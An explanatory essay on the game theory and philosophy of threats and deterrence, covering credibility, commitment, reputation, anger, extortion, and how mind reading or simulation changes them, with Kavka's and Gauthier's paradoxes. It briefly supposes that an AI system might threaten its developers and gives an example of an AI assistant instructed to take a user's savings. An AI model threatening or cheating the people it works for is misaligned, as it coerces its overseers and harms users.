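# Threats and deterrence when one side can read or alter the other's mind

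## What makes a threat credible, and when does it deter?

Deterrence means stopping someone from doing something by threatening harm if they do it. Armies deter invasions this way, and courts deter theft. The modern theory took shape in the 1950s, when economists and strategists concerned about nuclear war began to treat threats as moves in a game, in the mathematical sense of a situation where each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to choose. The theory mostly assumes that neither side can read the other's mind, so each guesses at the other's intentions from words, past conduct and visible preparations. That assumption fails once one side can inspect, predict or change how the other decides. A company that trains an AI system has some of this power over the system, which has no comparable view into the company.

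A threatener tries to change a target's conduct by saying it will impose a harm if the target acts, or fails to act, in a stated way. Henry Ian Schiller's philosophy of language paper *Is that a threat?* argues that every threat rests on a conditional, "if you do this, I will do that", even when the speaker leaves half of it out. A torturer who tells a prisoner what comes next is making an announcement rather than a threat, because nothing the prisoner does will change it.

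The political scientist Branislav Slantchev argues in *Military Threats* that, to succeed, a threatener has to persuade the target that force is likely enough to follow defiance, and has to make that prospect worse than giving way. Persuasion is usually the harder part. A threat is credible when the target has good reason to expect the threatener to carry it out if its condition is met, and a bluff is a threat that the threatener would not carry out. Some threats are credible without effort. Anyone would expect a country to fight for its own territory, for example. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) drew attention to threats that are harder to make credible because, once the target has defied them, carrying them out would hurt the threatener as well and gain it nothing.

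### A threat that costs both sides

Suppose the target gains 4 by transgressing and the threatener loses 6. If the threatener then punishes the target, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses another 3.

| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Target refrains | 0 | 0 |
| Target transgresses, threatener does nothing | 4 | −6 |
| Target transgresses, threatener punishes | −6 | −9 |

Both parties know these numbers. Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means starting from the last move. By then the target has transgressed, and the threatener has lost 6 that it cannot get back. Carrying out the threat would lower the threatener's payoff from −6 to −9, so it doesn't. The target can predict this. It gets 0 for refraining and 4 for transgressing, so it transgresses despite the threat.

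Another pair of plans also looks stable. The target plans to refrain, and the threatener plans to punish any transgression. Neither can do better by changing its own plan alone, because the target would fall from 0 to −6 and the threatener never has to carry out the punishment. A pair of plans with this property is a Nash equilibrium. The German economist Reinhard Selten thought this definition admitted too many pairs, so he introduced a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires each plan to be a best reply from every decision point onwards, including points the players never reach. The plan to punish fails this test just after a transgression, when the threatener would get −9 by punishing and −6 by doing nothing. Only "transgress, do nothing" survives. Subgame perfection thus gives a precise meaning to the claim that a threat is empty.

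### How likely must punishment be?

The target need not be certain of punishment for the threat to work. Call *p* the probability that the threatener punishes after a transgression, and *q* the probability that it inflicts the same harm on a target who has refrained. Transgressing is then worth 4 − 10*p* to the target and refraining is worth −10*q*. The target refrains when

*p* − *q* > 4/10.

For other payoffs, the threshold is the gain from transgressing divided by the harm of the punishment, so a punishment of 100 would deter the same act at a gap of just over 4 per cent.

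In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, Roger Myerson (2018) bases his account of deterrence on the difference between the threatener's responses to bad and good behaviour, *p* − *q*. If the threatener lashes out half the time whatever the target does, *p* and *q* are both 0.5. The target expects to lose 5 either way, so it may as well transgress and gain the 4. If *q* rises above 0.6, no threat can deter the target, since *p* cannot exceed 1. *q* may be high because the threatener sees transgressions that did not happen, or because the target suspects that the threatener means to attack anyway.

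A deterrent threat therefore includes a promise not to punish a target that complies. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes a gunman who warns that he will shoot if the listener takes one more step. The warning works only if the listener also believes that standing still is safe. Myerson calls the willingness to carry out the threat resolve and the willingness to keep the promise restraint, and notes that the two conflict. In the example, punishing lowers the threatener's payoff by 3 whatever the target has done, so the threatener has no wish to punish a compliant target, but its resolve is also weaker. A threatener that enjoyed punishing would have trouble with restraint instead. Myerson expects weak states to struggle more with resolve and very strong ones with restraint, and he thinks that voters pay too much attention to resolve.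 He also distinguishes two traits that people call craziness. Indifference to the losses from fighting raises *p*, while unpredictability makes the difference between *p* and *q* less clear.

### Where credibility comes from

A threatener who wants a high *p* has to change the fact that punishing (−9) is worse for it than doing nothing (−6). The most direct way is to remove the option of doing nothing. Schelling observes that a truth is easier to prove than a falsehood, so the way to convince someone that you will do something is to make it true. He gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The buyer then really will not go higher. Similarly, the threatener could post a bond that it loses if it fails to punish. Any bond above 3 would make doing nothing worse than −9.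 This is a commitment, meaning a step or disposition that makes the threatener carry out the threat even when doing so leaves it worse off at that moment. An army commits itself more crudely when it burns the bridge behind it so that it cannot retreat.

Such a step works only if the target sees it and the threatener cannot undo it. Schelling points out that the seller may go to the third party and pay to have the bet cancelled. A commitment also needs a clear line to defend, and a target can cross that line gradually, in steps too small to trigger the threatened response. A committed threatener ends at −9 if the target transgresses anyway, while an uncommitted one ends at −6 for certain, so commitment is worthwhile here only if it makes the target refrain with a probability above one third. In the worst case, two parties bind themselves at the same moment, each unaware of the other's step,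 and both are stuck with a result that neither wanted.

Reputation also changes the calculation, because it adds future encounters. The threatener loses 3 by punishing today and 6 from each later transgression, so punishing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of one later transgression by more than half. This requires that both sides care about the future and that an audience learns what happened. Myerson stresses that a reputation exists in other people's opinions, and that the audience has to judge whether the condition of the threat was met. Backward induction is a problem here too. In the last encounter, the threatener has no reputation left to protect and so does not punish. Punishing in the encounter before would therefore gain nothing, and so on back to the first encounter. Slantchev (2014) applies the same reasoning in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, to a stylised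 exchange of land for security. Both sides would get 5 by completing the exchange, yet it stops before the first step, with payoffs of 1 and 0. He expects real negotiators to get a few steps further because they are unsure of each other's incentives.

Anger can make a threat credible. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) models a player who becomes frustrated when he gets less than he expected and then takes some satisfaction in the other's loss. In one version of the game, the first player can share, which gives her 7 and the second player 13, or grab. After a grab, the second player can accept 3 and leave her 17, or punish, which leaves both with nothing. A second player who cares only about money accepts. One who expected 13 is 10 short, and in the model even a slight taste for revenge then makes him punish. Had he expected the grab, he would feel no frustration and would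 accept. Making a threat can therefore help lead him to carry it out, because if he thinks the first player believes it, he comes to expect the 13.

In the experiment reported in *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019), 294 people played twenty rounds with changing partners and payoffs. In the basic game, first players shared 65.84 per cent of the time after a threat and 46.42 per cent after any other message. When first players grabbed instead of sharing, second players punished them 43.07 per cent of the time if they had threatened to and 17.65 per cent if they had not. Second players chose when to threaten, so this gap may partly reflect who threatens and when, though it persists in regressions that control for the individual and the payoffs. More than half of the threats that first players defied were bluffs. In an earlier experiment described in the paper's literature review, threateners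 punished even less reliably, carrying out one of the five threats that were tested.

The 2025 draft also compares how likely first players thought punishment was with how likely second players said they were to punish, which matters more for what a mind-reader would find. Without messages, in the basic game, the averages were close, at 41 and 38 per cent. With messages, they were 60 and 45 per cent. Messages raised the belief in punishment more than the intention to punish, so part of the deterrence came from first players overestimating how likely their partners were to punish.

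A threatener can also delegate the decision to someone with different payoffs. An agent who bears none of the threatener's loss of 3, and who earns a fee for punishing, has no reason to hold back. Schelling's everyday example is an insurance company, which can threaten to go to court more convincingly than its customer can because it has a reputation to maintain for later accidents. His military example is a proposal, raised in the 1964 American election campaign, to let field commanders decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But the target has to believe that the decision has been delegated. Slantchev remarks that a ruler used to absolute power may not accept that a president cannot overrule his legislature.

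When a punishment is so terrible that no one would order it, a threatener may still be able to start something it does not fully control, such as a military alert or a naval confrontation, and leave the target to decide whether to let the danger continue. Schelling (1980; first published in 1960) devotes a chapter of *Strategy of Conflict* to this "threat that leaves something to chance". In the running example, a risk of punishment just above 40 per cent is enough to deter the target. If the target defies the threat anyway, the threatener's expected payoff is about −7.2 instead of −9.

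How much a defender gains by threatening a risk of war rather than certain war depends on the opponent. In Slantchev's example, the defender does not know whether a challenger is weak or tough, and a weak challenger backs down only if the risk of war exceeds 80 per cent. A defender who puts the chance of a tough challenger at 83 per cent will accept a risk of up to 82 per cent, which is just enough to deter a weak one. At 90 per cent, the defender will accept a risk of no more than 44 per cent, which is too little. If the defender could threaten only certain war, it would give up whenever it put the chance of a tough challenger above 80 per cent. Being able to threaten a risk of war raises that limit by about three percentage points.

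### Does the punishment have to hurt the target more?

A threat can deter even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, though people often assume otherwise. The deterrence condition includes the target's 4 and 10 but not the threatener's 3. If that 3 were 30, so that punishment hurt the threatener three times as much as the target, the threshold would still be 0.4. Schelling's example is a driver who threatens to smash an old car with a new one. Slantchev makes the same point with a simplified model of the Cuban missile crisis. He makes war half as painful for the Soviet side and just as painful as before for the American side, and the Soviet side still backs down.

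The loss a threatener would suffer by carrying out a threat matters earlier, when the target estimates *p*, the probability that the threatener will do it. That loss determines how large a bond, or how valuable a reputation, the threatener needs before anyone should believe that *p* is high. A target who could see that the commitment was real would not need to consider the threatener's loss.

### Deterrence and extortion

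The same arithmetic applies to extortion. Suppose the threatener demands a payment of 4 from a target who owes it nothing, and threatens the same punishment for refusal. If the target pays, the payoffs are (−4, 4); if it refuses and nothing follows, (0, 0); if it refuses and the threatener punishes, (−10, −3). As before, the target does better to pay when *p* − *q* exceeds 4/10, and a threatener free to choose after a refusal does nothing, since 0 is better than −3.

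Deterrence and extortion differ in where the parties would stand if nobody had made a threat. A deterrent threat is meant to prevent an act by the target, here one that would leave the threatener 6 worse off. Extortion is a threat of harm made to obtain something the target would not otherwise give. An extortioner who expects a refusal can make no threat and stay at 0, whereas a threatener who fails to deter the act loses 6 anyway. A settled policy of refusal may therefore discourage extortion more readily than deterrent threats. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because the parties may disagree about who was entitled to what beforehand. Schelling considers it extortionate to bring a purely punitive change in an unrelated tariff into talks about cheese and cars, but the government making the threat might well describe it as a defence of its exporters.

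Schelling also distinguished deterring someone from starting an action from compelling them to perform one, which he called compellence. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a demand for action needs a deadline, and the target needs to know what will happen after they comply. Extortion usually takes this form and is weakest on the second requirement. If the extortioner is likely to take the 4 and then inflict the harm anyway, *q* is high and the target gains little by paying.

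### Reading and altering a mind

So far the target has had to infer *p* from outward signs such as bonds, reputations and displays of temper. Reading a mind means learning another party's intentions, dispositions or future choices more directly, by inspection, prediction or simulation. Simulation means running a copy or model of an agent to learn what it will do. The accuracy of a reading is the probability that the reader classifies the other party's disposition correctly. A target with an accurate reading could tell a committed threatener from a bluffer and ignore the bluffer. Altering a mind means changing another party's beliefs, preferences or dispositions by persuasion, training, editing or resetting. A target that could alter the threatener's mind could lower *p*.

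In the basic case, the target can read or alter the threatener's mind, but the threatener can do neither to the target. If the threatener has the access instead, it can use its predictions to pick out targets likely to give in. People and AI systems each have some access to the other, but of unequal kinds. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, run copies of it in staged situations and retrain it. The model has to rely on what people write and do to read them, and on persuasion to change their minds. Either side may make the threat.

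## What changes when the target can read the threatener's mind?

A target that can read the threatener's mind detects bluffs more often. It also has better reason to believe a threatener who means it, so mind reading can make a threat work that would otherwise have failed. Which effect matters more depends on how many threateners are sincere.

### Bluffers and committed threateners

As in the basic example, a transgression raises the target's payoff by 4 and lowers the threatener's by 6, and punishment lowers the target's payoff by 10 and the threatener's by another 3. In this version, a share *s* of threateners are committed and will punish any transgression, while the rest are bluffers who never punish. They all make the same threat, and none of them harms a target that refrains.

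A target that cannot tell committed threateners from bluffers faces a probability of punishment equal to *s*. If *s* is above 0.4, the target refrains, so bluffers benefit from the deterrence that committed threateners provide. If *s* is lower, it transgresses even when the threatener is committed.

Now give the target a reading with an accuracy *r* of 0.9, so that it classifies nine in ten committed threateners as committed and nine in ten bluffers as bluffers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a threatener who reads as committed really is:

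*sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)).

If half of all threateners are committed, a threatener who reads as committed has a 0.9 chance of being committed, and one who reads as a bluffer still has a 0.1 chance. The target refrains in the first case and transgresses in the second. It now defies nine in ten bluffers, all of whom it would have obeyed before it could read the threatener's mind.

If only a fifth of threateners are committed, one who reads as committed is actually committed with probability 0.18/0.26, or 0.69. That is well above the 0.4 threshold, so the target refrains. Without the reading, it would have defied every threat.

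| Share committed | Reading | Target | Committed threatener | Bluffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 accurate | 1.5 | −0.9 | −5.4 |
| 0.2 | none | 2 | −9 | −6 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 accurate | 2.76 | −0.9 | −5.4 |

When half of the threateners are committed, the target gains and the threateners lose. Even the committed ones lose a little, because the target misreads one in ten of them and transgresses, and they then carry out a punishment that hurts them too. When a fifth are committed, everyone gains. Before it could read minds, the target was punished by a committed threatener one time in five. It now avoids most of those punishments, but it also gives way to a few bluffers it misreads, so the bluffers gain slightly.

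In both cases, the target faces the same threateners whether or not it can read their minds. Reading them cannot leave the target worse off, because it can ignore what it learns. The target can lose only if being readable changes the mix of threateners it faces.

### When does commitment pay?

Suppose, then, that a threatener can choose its disposition, and that the target acts on the reading. A committed threatener suffers only when the target misreads it, and then ends at −9. Its expected payoff is −9(1 − *r*). An uncommitted one suffers when the target reads it correctly, and then ends at −6, so it expects −6*r*. Commitment is better when

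9(1 − *r*) < 6*r*, that is, when *r* > 0.6.

This standard is not demanding, since a coin toss would get 0.5, but whether people and AI systems meet it when reading one another has to be measured. The threshold depends on how much the threatener loses by punishing, because the target may misread a committed threatener, who then has to punish and take that loss. If the threatener lost nothing by punishing, any reading better than chance would make commitment worthwhile. If it lost 30 instead of 3, the accuracy would have to exceed 0.86.

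With the payoffs used earlier, a committed extortioner receives 4 if the target reads them correctly and loses 3 if the target misreads them. A bluffer receives 4 only if misread. Commitment is therefore better when the target reads correctly more than 7/11 (about 64%) of the time. Sincere extortioners benefit from accurate enough reading, much as sincere defenders do.

All this assumes that the target acts on the reading, which it will not always do. When nearly all threateners are of one kind, a reading that indicates the other kind is probably wrong.

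| Accuracy | Target acts on the reading when *s* is between | Committed threatener expects | Bluffer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.31 and 0.50 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 and 0.67 | −2.25 | −4.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 and 0.86 | −0.9 | −5.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 and 0.99 | −0.09 | −5.94 |

If the target reads threateners with 90 per cent accuracy and 90 per cent of them are committed, it will read eighteen in every hundred as bluffers, nine of them wrongly. Defying any of the eighteen carries an even chance of punishment, which is enough to deter the target whatever its reading. Bluffers then do just as well as committed threateners, so nothing drives them out. At this accuracy, that happens once the committed share, *s*, passes about 0.86. More accurate reading leaves less room for bluffing, but some remains unless accuracy is perfect.

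Deterrence also requires a minimum share of committed threateners. If only 5 per cent are committed, a threatener whom the target reads as committed is still more likely to be a misread bluffer, so the target transgresses against everyone. Committed threateners end at −9 and bluffers at −6. Commitment would leave threateners much better off if enough of them adopted it together, but the first to adopt it do worse than those who keep bluffing.

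Bluffing can also survive perfect reading if reading is expensive. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games where one player can pay to run an error-free simulation of the other. In their main example, which involves a promise rather than a threat, Alice can entrust her savings of $100,000 to an AI assistant sold by a company called Bobble. If the assistant behaves, Alice and Bobble split a profit of $50,000, but Bobble may have instructed it to take everything. Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant first, and the assistant either cannot tell that she is doing so or cannot react. In the equilibrium where she deals with Bobble, she simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts the assistant without checking, while Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time, since Alice would stop paying to check if it cheated less.

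Alice simulates five times in six over a wide range of simulation fees. Lowering the fee within that range does not change how often she simulates, but it makes Bobble cheat less. The same logic applies to threats. If our target had to give up 0.4 for a perfect reading, the reading would be worthwhile only while more than one threatener in ten was bluffing, since each bluff exposed is worth 4.

### Anger as a guarantee

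People rarely choose their dispositions the way the calculation above supposes, but they do have tempers, and some economists have argued that a temper has the same effect. Jack Hirshleifer's paper *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* states the idea in its title, and Robert Frank developed it in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarises the argument that anger makes you punish someone who has cheated you even when doing so would leave you worse off. Someone with that temper is committed in the sense used here, without posting a bond or cutting off their own retreat.

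A temper deters only if other people can detect it. Frank (1987) makes this point about trust in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*. A blush may embarrass a liar by giving him away, but where business depends on trust, a person benefits if others know that he blushes. Frank then asks which tastes would emerge if tastes survived according to how well they helped people commit to actions they would later prefer to avoid. The model is about honesty, but it extends easily to threats, because a person whose rage shows on his face can make credible threats that a blank-faced person cannot.

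*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an experiment on this question using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a pot of money, here one dollar, and the other either accepts the split or destroys the whole pot. Before making an offer, the proposer saw a written demand and a short video of the responder's face. The responder was an actress with a preset message, who demanded either half the pot or 70 per cent of it, with an angry or a neutral expression. When she demanded 70 per cent, proposers offered more, on average, if she looked angry, but her expression made no difference when she demanded half.

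The second result is more informative. People often reject offers below half, so a threat to do so is believable even without an angry face. If anger simply frightened proposers or made them feel guilty, it should have raised their offers in both conditions. It raised them only where the threat was doubtful, which suggests that proposers took the angry face as evidence of what she would do.

But the actress was following a script. The proposers were reacting to a sign of commitment with no commitment behind it, so the experiment shows that people try to read tempers but not that they do it well. Reed and DeScioli's work on promises doesn't show this either. They filmed people talking before a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, although both would earn more if both cooperated. People who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, whether or not the smile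 had the muscle movement that psychologists associate with real feeling. Their partners were not reliably more likely to cooperate in return. The partners may have distrusted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance to exploit the other player's cooperation.

The obvious objection to treating emotions as guarantees is that they can be faked. If an angry face wins concessions, bluffers have a reason to learn to make one. As they do, an angry face becomes weaker evidence of real anger, and in our example a temper stops benefiting the threatener once the accuracy of reading falls below 0.6. The theory needs anger to be hard to fake, or at least harder to fake than to feel. *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) raises a different objection. It argues that Frank has to assume what the philosopher David Gauthier called a constrained maximiser, an agent who sticks to a cooperative disposition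 even when departing from it would be more advantageous. The paper treats the criticism of that idea as devastating and examines how much of Frank's theory can survive without it.

### Would readable dispositions spread?

Part of Frank's theory is that tempers evolved because they benefited the people who had them. Game theorists examine claims like this with models in which preferences evolve. Each player acts on its own preferences, but preferences spread according to the real payoffs they bring. A vengeful threatener may prefer punishing to doing nothing, even though punishing lowers its real payoff from −6 to −9. If targets can see that preference, they refrain from transgressing, so the vengeful threatener ends at 0 and vengefulness spreads. If they can't, they treat vengeful and placid threateners alike, and the vengeful ones get a lower payoff than the placid ones whenever a target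 transgresses.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya worked out a general version in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). They found that when players can observe each other's preferences, and any preference can arise, stable behaviour must be efficient, which roughly means that the players could not all do better by changing their behaviour together. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* attributes this to what earlier work called the "secret handshake". Suppose everyone in a population follows a habit that gives each player a payoff of 1. If they all followed a different habit, each would get 2, but two players who follow different habits get nothing. Newcomers who recognise one another can follow the better habit among themselves and the old one with everybody else. They never get less than the others and sometimes get more, so they multiply.

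The handshake does not need to work often. Pardo's *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (2017) restates the result that inefficient behaviour can become unstable even if players only very rarely get a signal that fully reveals the other's preferences. This holds even for strict Nash equilibria, in which anyone who deviates alone does strictly worse. Pardo adds that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium remains stable, however often the signal arrives.

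Readings of a threatener can also be weak in two ways, by being unreliable or by being rare, and the consequences differ. Suppose the target occasionally sees the threatener's disposition with certainty and otherwise learns nothing. When *s* is above 0.4, unread threateners deter anyway. Committed threateners then lose nothing, while bluffers lose 6 each time a target reads them, so bluffing is the worse choice however rare the readings are. When *s* is below 0.4, unread threateners deter no one, and commitment is worthwhile only if targets read more than a third of threateners. But a target that reads a lone committed threatener with certainty believes it, even though bluffers outnumber it. A target whose readings were right nine times in ten would have put the result down to error.

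The efficiency theorem does not apply directly to threats, because it covers games in which both players have the same options and payoffs, and a threatener and its target do not. Efficiency also does not imply that readable tempers are good for everyone. Deterrence happens to raise the combined payoff in our example from −2 to 0. Successful extortion only moves 4 from one party to the other, yet a readable willingness to punish refusal would still spread among extortioners.

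*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* challenges the usual assumption in models of this kind that agents always choose the best response given their preferences and their beliefs about the other player. That assumption excludes agents that commit to an action whatever they believe about the other player. When such agents are included, preferences that give weight to another's gains or losses are no longer the only stable outcome. Evolution might then produce Frank's hot tempers, or it might produce agents that punish by rule, without anger.

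### Translucent players

In the models so far, the target inspects the threatener's disposition. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, start from the threatener's side and ask how people choose when they suspect that others can partly see through them. Standard game theory assumes that players are opaque, so if one player changes her plan, the other's stays the same. A translucent player believes that changing her plan might lead the other player to change his.

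*Translucent Players* (2016), which applies the idea to cooperation, assumes a player believes that if she switches strategy, the other player will detect the switch with some probability α and switch as well. Suppose the threatener plans to punish and the target plans to refrain. An opaque threatener could drop its plan and lose nothing, because the target would still refrain. A translucent one expects to lose 6α, because a target that detected the change would transgress. If the threatener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the target will transgress anyway, it expects to lose 0.9 by keeping the plan and 0.6 plus 5.4α by dropping it, so keeping it is better when α exceeds about 0.06.

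This threshold is much lower than the 0.6 in the earlier calculation, but the two numbers measure different things. In the earlier calculation, a target that read the threatener with accuracy 0.6 would wrongly defy a committed threatener four times in ten. Those errors make commitment less worthwhile, so the threshold is higher. In this model the target never mistakes a sincere threatener for a bluffer, and α is only the chance that it notices a change of heart.

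Halpern and Pass also ask what players can expect of each other if all of them are rational and translucent. They define a condition, common counterfactual belief of rationality, under which each player is rational, believes the others would still be rational even if she switched strategies, believes that they believe the same, and so on. They find that translucent players can reach significantly more efficient outcomes than opaque ones. However, translucency gives a threatener a reason to keep its plan only while the target is still deciding. After a transgression, the threatener has no decision left to influence and again compares −9 with −6.

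### Noise about a move and noise about a disposition

A readable disposition gives the threatener something like a first move, because the target sees what the threatener has settled on doing and then responds. Kovařík and colleagues prove a version of this for error-free simulation. If a subsidy makes the cost of simulating negative, the simulator always simulates, and the simulated player becomes the leader, who commits first. Economists had already studied how accurately a first move must be observed for it to be worth making.

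In *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), Kyle Bagwell showed that the slightest noise in observing a move can destroy its value as a commitment. Suppose the threatener can commit by posting a bond, which costs 0.9 to arrange. If the target sees the bond perfectly, the threatener posts it, the target refrains, and the threatener ends at −0.9 instead of −6. Now suppose the target's observation is wrong one time in a hundred. The target can't be certain that the threatener will post the bond. If it were certain and then saw no bond, it would conclude that it had made an observation error and refrain anyway, so a threatener who knew this would save the 0.9 by not posting. The only stable pair of plans that involves no randomising is for the threatener to post nothing and the target to transgress whatever it sees. The threatener then ends at −6, which is 5.1 worse than with perfect observation.

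Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the paradox comes from leaving out mixed strategies, in which players randomise between plans. In the bond example, suppose the threatener posts the bond with probability 0.985. A target that sees no bond is unsure whether it has missed one, and is indifferent between its two options. If it transgresses about 15 per cent of the time when it sees no bond, that risk is just enough to make posting the bond worthwhile. The threatener ends at about −0.91, almost what it would get with perfect observation, and the gap closes as the noise disappears. Van Damme and Hurkens showed that such an equilibrium exists generally. The worse equilibrium also exists, and they argued for the better one by offering a theory of how players select between equilibria.

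The reply is convincing as mathematics but less plausible as a description of behaviour, because the target has to randomise at a precise rate when it has no reason of its own to prefer that rate.

Noise is less troublesome when the target reads a disposition rather than a choice, and a small error does only a little damage. In Bagwell's argument, the signal becomes worthless because the target already knows what the threatener will choose, and the threatener can exploit that certainty at the last moment. With dispositions, the target faces a mixed population and does not know which kind of threatener it has met, so even a flawed reading shifts its estimate, as from 0.2 to 0.69 in the earlier example. The threatener also cannot switch to a less burdensome disposition just before the encounter.

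The contrast fades if dispositions can change between encounters. Suppose that becoming committed lowers a threatener's payoff by 0.9, and threateners drift towards whichever disposition does better. At an accuracy of 0.9, the committed share rises while it is between 0.07 and 0.86. Above 0.86 the target no longer heeds the reading, so commitment lowers the payoff without any benefit and the share falls back. About one threatener in seven therefore goes on bluffing. This is the balance that van Damme and Hurkens describe, except that no individual has to randomise.

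Anger falls somewhere between a move and a disposition. In the model of Dufwenberg and colleagues, a player's taste for revenge is fixed, but his frustration depends on what he expected. The same temper can therefore lead him to punish a grab if he has made a threat and to accept it if he has kept silent. To know whether it will be punished, a target must read the threatener's expectations as well as his temper.

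## Can someone sincerely intend a threat that would be costly to carry out?

People can make threats without meaning them. Schiller notes that even a "true threat" under American law does not require the speaker to intend to carry it out. The philosopher Alexander Pruss argues that an empty threat may also be morally permissible. He imagines that a thief in a bathing suit, who is obviously unarmed, has grabbed your phone. You point a realistic fake pistol at him and shout at him to drop the phone. Pruss thinks you would be deceiving the thief but not lying to him, because a threat is not a promise. If the thief kept running and you did nothing, he would have no right to feel betrayed. He also doesn't need to believe that you will shoot, only to think it likely enough to be afraid.

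A bluff won't deter a target that can read minds accurately, because the target will see that the threatener doesn't intend to punish. The threatener must therefore intend to carry out the threat. In the running example, this means intending an action that would lower its own payoff from −6 to −9. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can intend this, and whether it should carry out the threat if deterrence fails.

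### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The nation has to intend to carry out the threat, because its rival would probably learn of a bluff through leaks or espionage. But if the attack came, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliating would kill millions of innocent people. Kavka calls cases like this special deterrent situations. In these cases, the intention would also very likely deter a terrible wrong, and retaliating would do about as much harm as the wrong itself, or less. Kavka thought few real cases would qualify, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working. Bluffing doesn't work against a target that reads minds, because the target can see that the defender doesn't intend to retaliate.

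Kavka derives three paradoxes from such cases. The first is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This conflicts with the principle, which most moral philosophers had taken for granted, that it is wrong to intend to do something wrong. If I intend to kill my neighbour the next time he insults me, I am hardly less guilty if he keeps quiet. Kavka replies that an intention formed to deter is unusual because, if it works, the occasion for acting on it never arises. The intention also influences other people whether or not anyone acts on it, and in a special deterrent situation that influence matters more than the small risk of having to retaliate.

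The second paradox is that a rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention. He knows that he would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. If he doesn't accept them as conclusive for him, he isn't good, and if he accepts them but remains disposed to retaliate, he isn't rational. He can vow to retaliate, but Kavka counts this only as trying to form the intention.

Third, a good person can therefore be right to corrupt himself. He might enter a re-education programme hoping to come out caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. By the same reasoning, a vengeful person can be wrong to reform. Kavka compares self-corruption to delegating the punishment, except that the delegate is the defender's own future self, with altered values.

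In the running example, the reasons against punishing are self-interested rather than moral, but the argument is similar. The threatener would like to intend to punish, but it knows it would have no reason to punish after a transgression. If it is rational, it expects not to punish, so it can't intend to.

This assumes that the threatener takes no satisfaction in revenge. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* considers the view that a rational agent cannot have senseless revenge as an end, perhaps because rationality involves more than pursuing whatever ends one has. If rationality is only about means, a rational agent could have such an end. A threatener that valued revenge at more than the 3 it would lose by punishing would then have a reason to punish, and the paradox would not arise.

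### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents the same difficulty without a threat. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner, which you trust completely, will detect whether you have the intention at midnight. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink, and you will be free to change your mind and keep the money.

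You would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But you know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You could plan to form the intention at midnight and drop it in the morning, but someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. The contract also forbids tricks such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, seeing a hypnotist, or arranging to forget the relevant facts.

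Kavka concludes that people cannot intend whatever they like, because their reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as their evidence limits what they can believe. In his toxin puzzle, you have an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it.

*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* distinguishes being unable to form an intention at all from being unable to form it rationally. Someone who is only unable to form it rationally could still acquire it through hypnosis or some other non-rational process. The second paradox is about rational agents, so it doesn't rule out a threatener coming to mean its threat in this way.

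### Gauthier's argument from intention to action

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a rational agent could intend to retaliate and should then do so. MacIntosh explains in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) that the argument concerns cases where intending an act is best for the agent but performing it is not. Gauthier holds that the intention is rational because having it is best, and that it is then rational to act on it.

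Suppose a sincere intention to punish would probably deter the target, so the threatener has good reason to form it, but the target does the forbidden act anyway. Gauthier argued in 1984 that it is then rational for the threatener to punish, even with a payoff of −9. A threatener who accepts this argument in advance can form the intention without expecting to abandon it.

David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, sides with Kavka in holding that forming the intention can be rational without making it rational to retaliate. Gauthier had called this position inconsistent, arguing that someone who accepts a policy cannot reject the actions it requires. Lewis answers that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two different actions, so the first can be right even though it may cause the second, which would be wrong.

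In a footnote, Lewis offers a better argument for Gauthier's side. To form an intention to retaliate, you would have to give yourself a desire that would move you to do it, not just mutter "I shall". Retaliating would then satisfy a desire you really had. Lewis replies that if this new desire conflicts with everything else you want, retaliation is rational only in a minimal sense. That seems right, but a threatener that has given itself a strong enough desire for revenge will punish the target whether or not doing so is rational.

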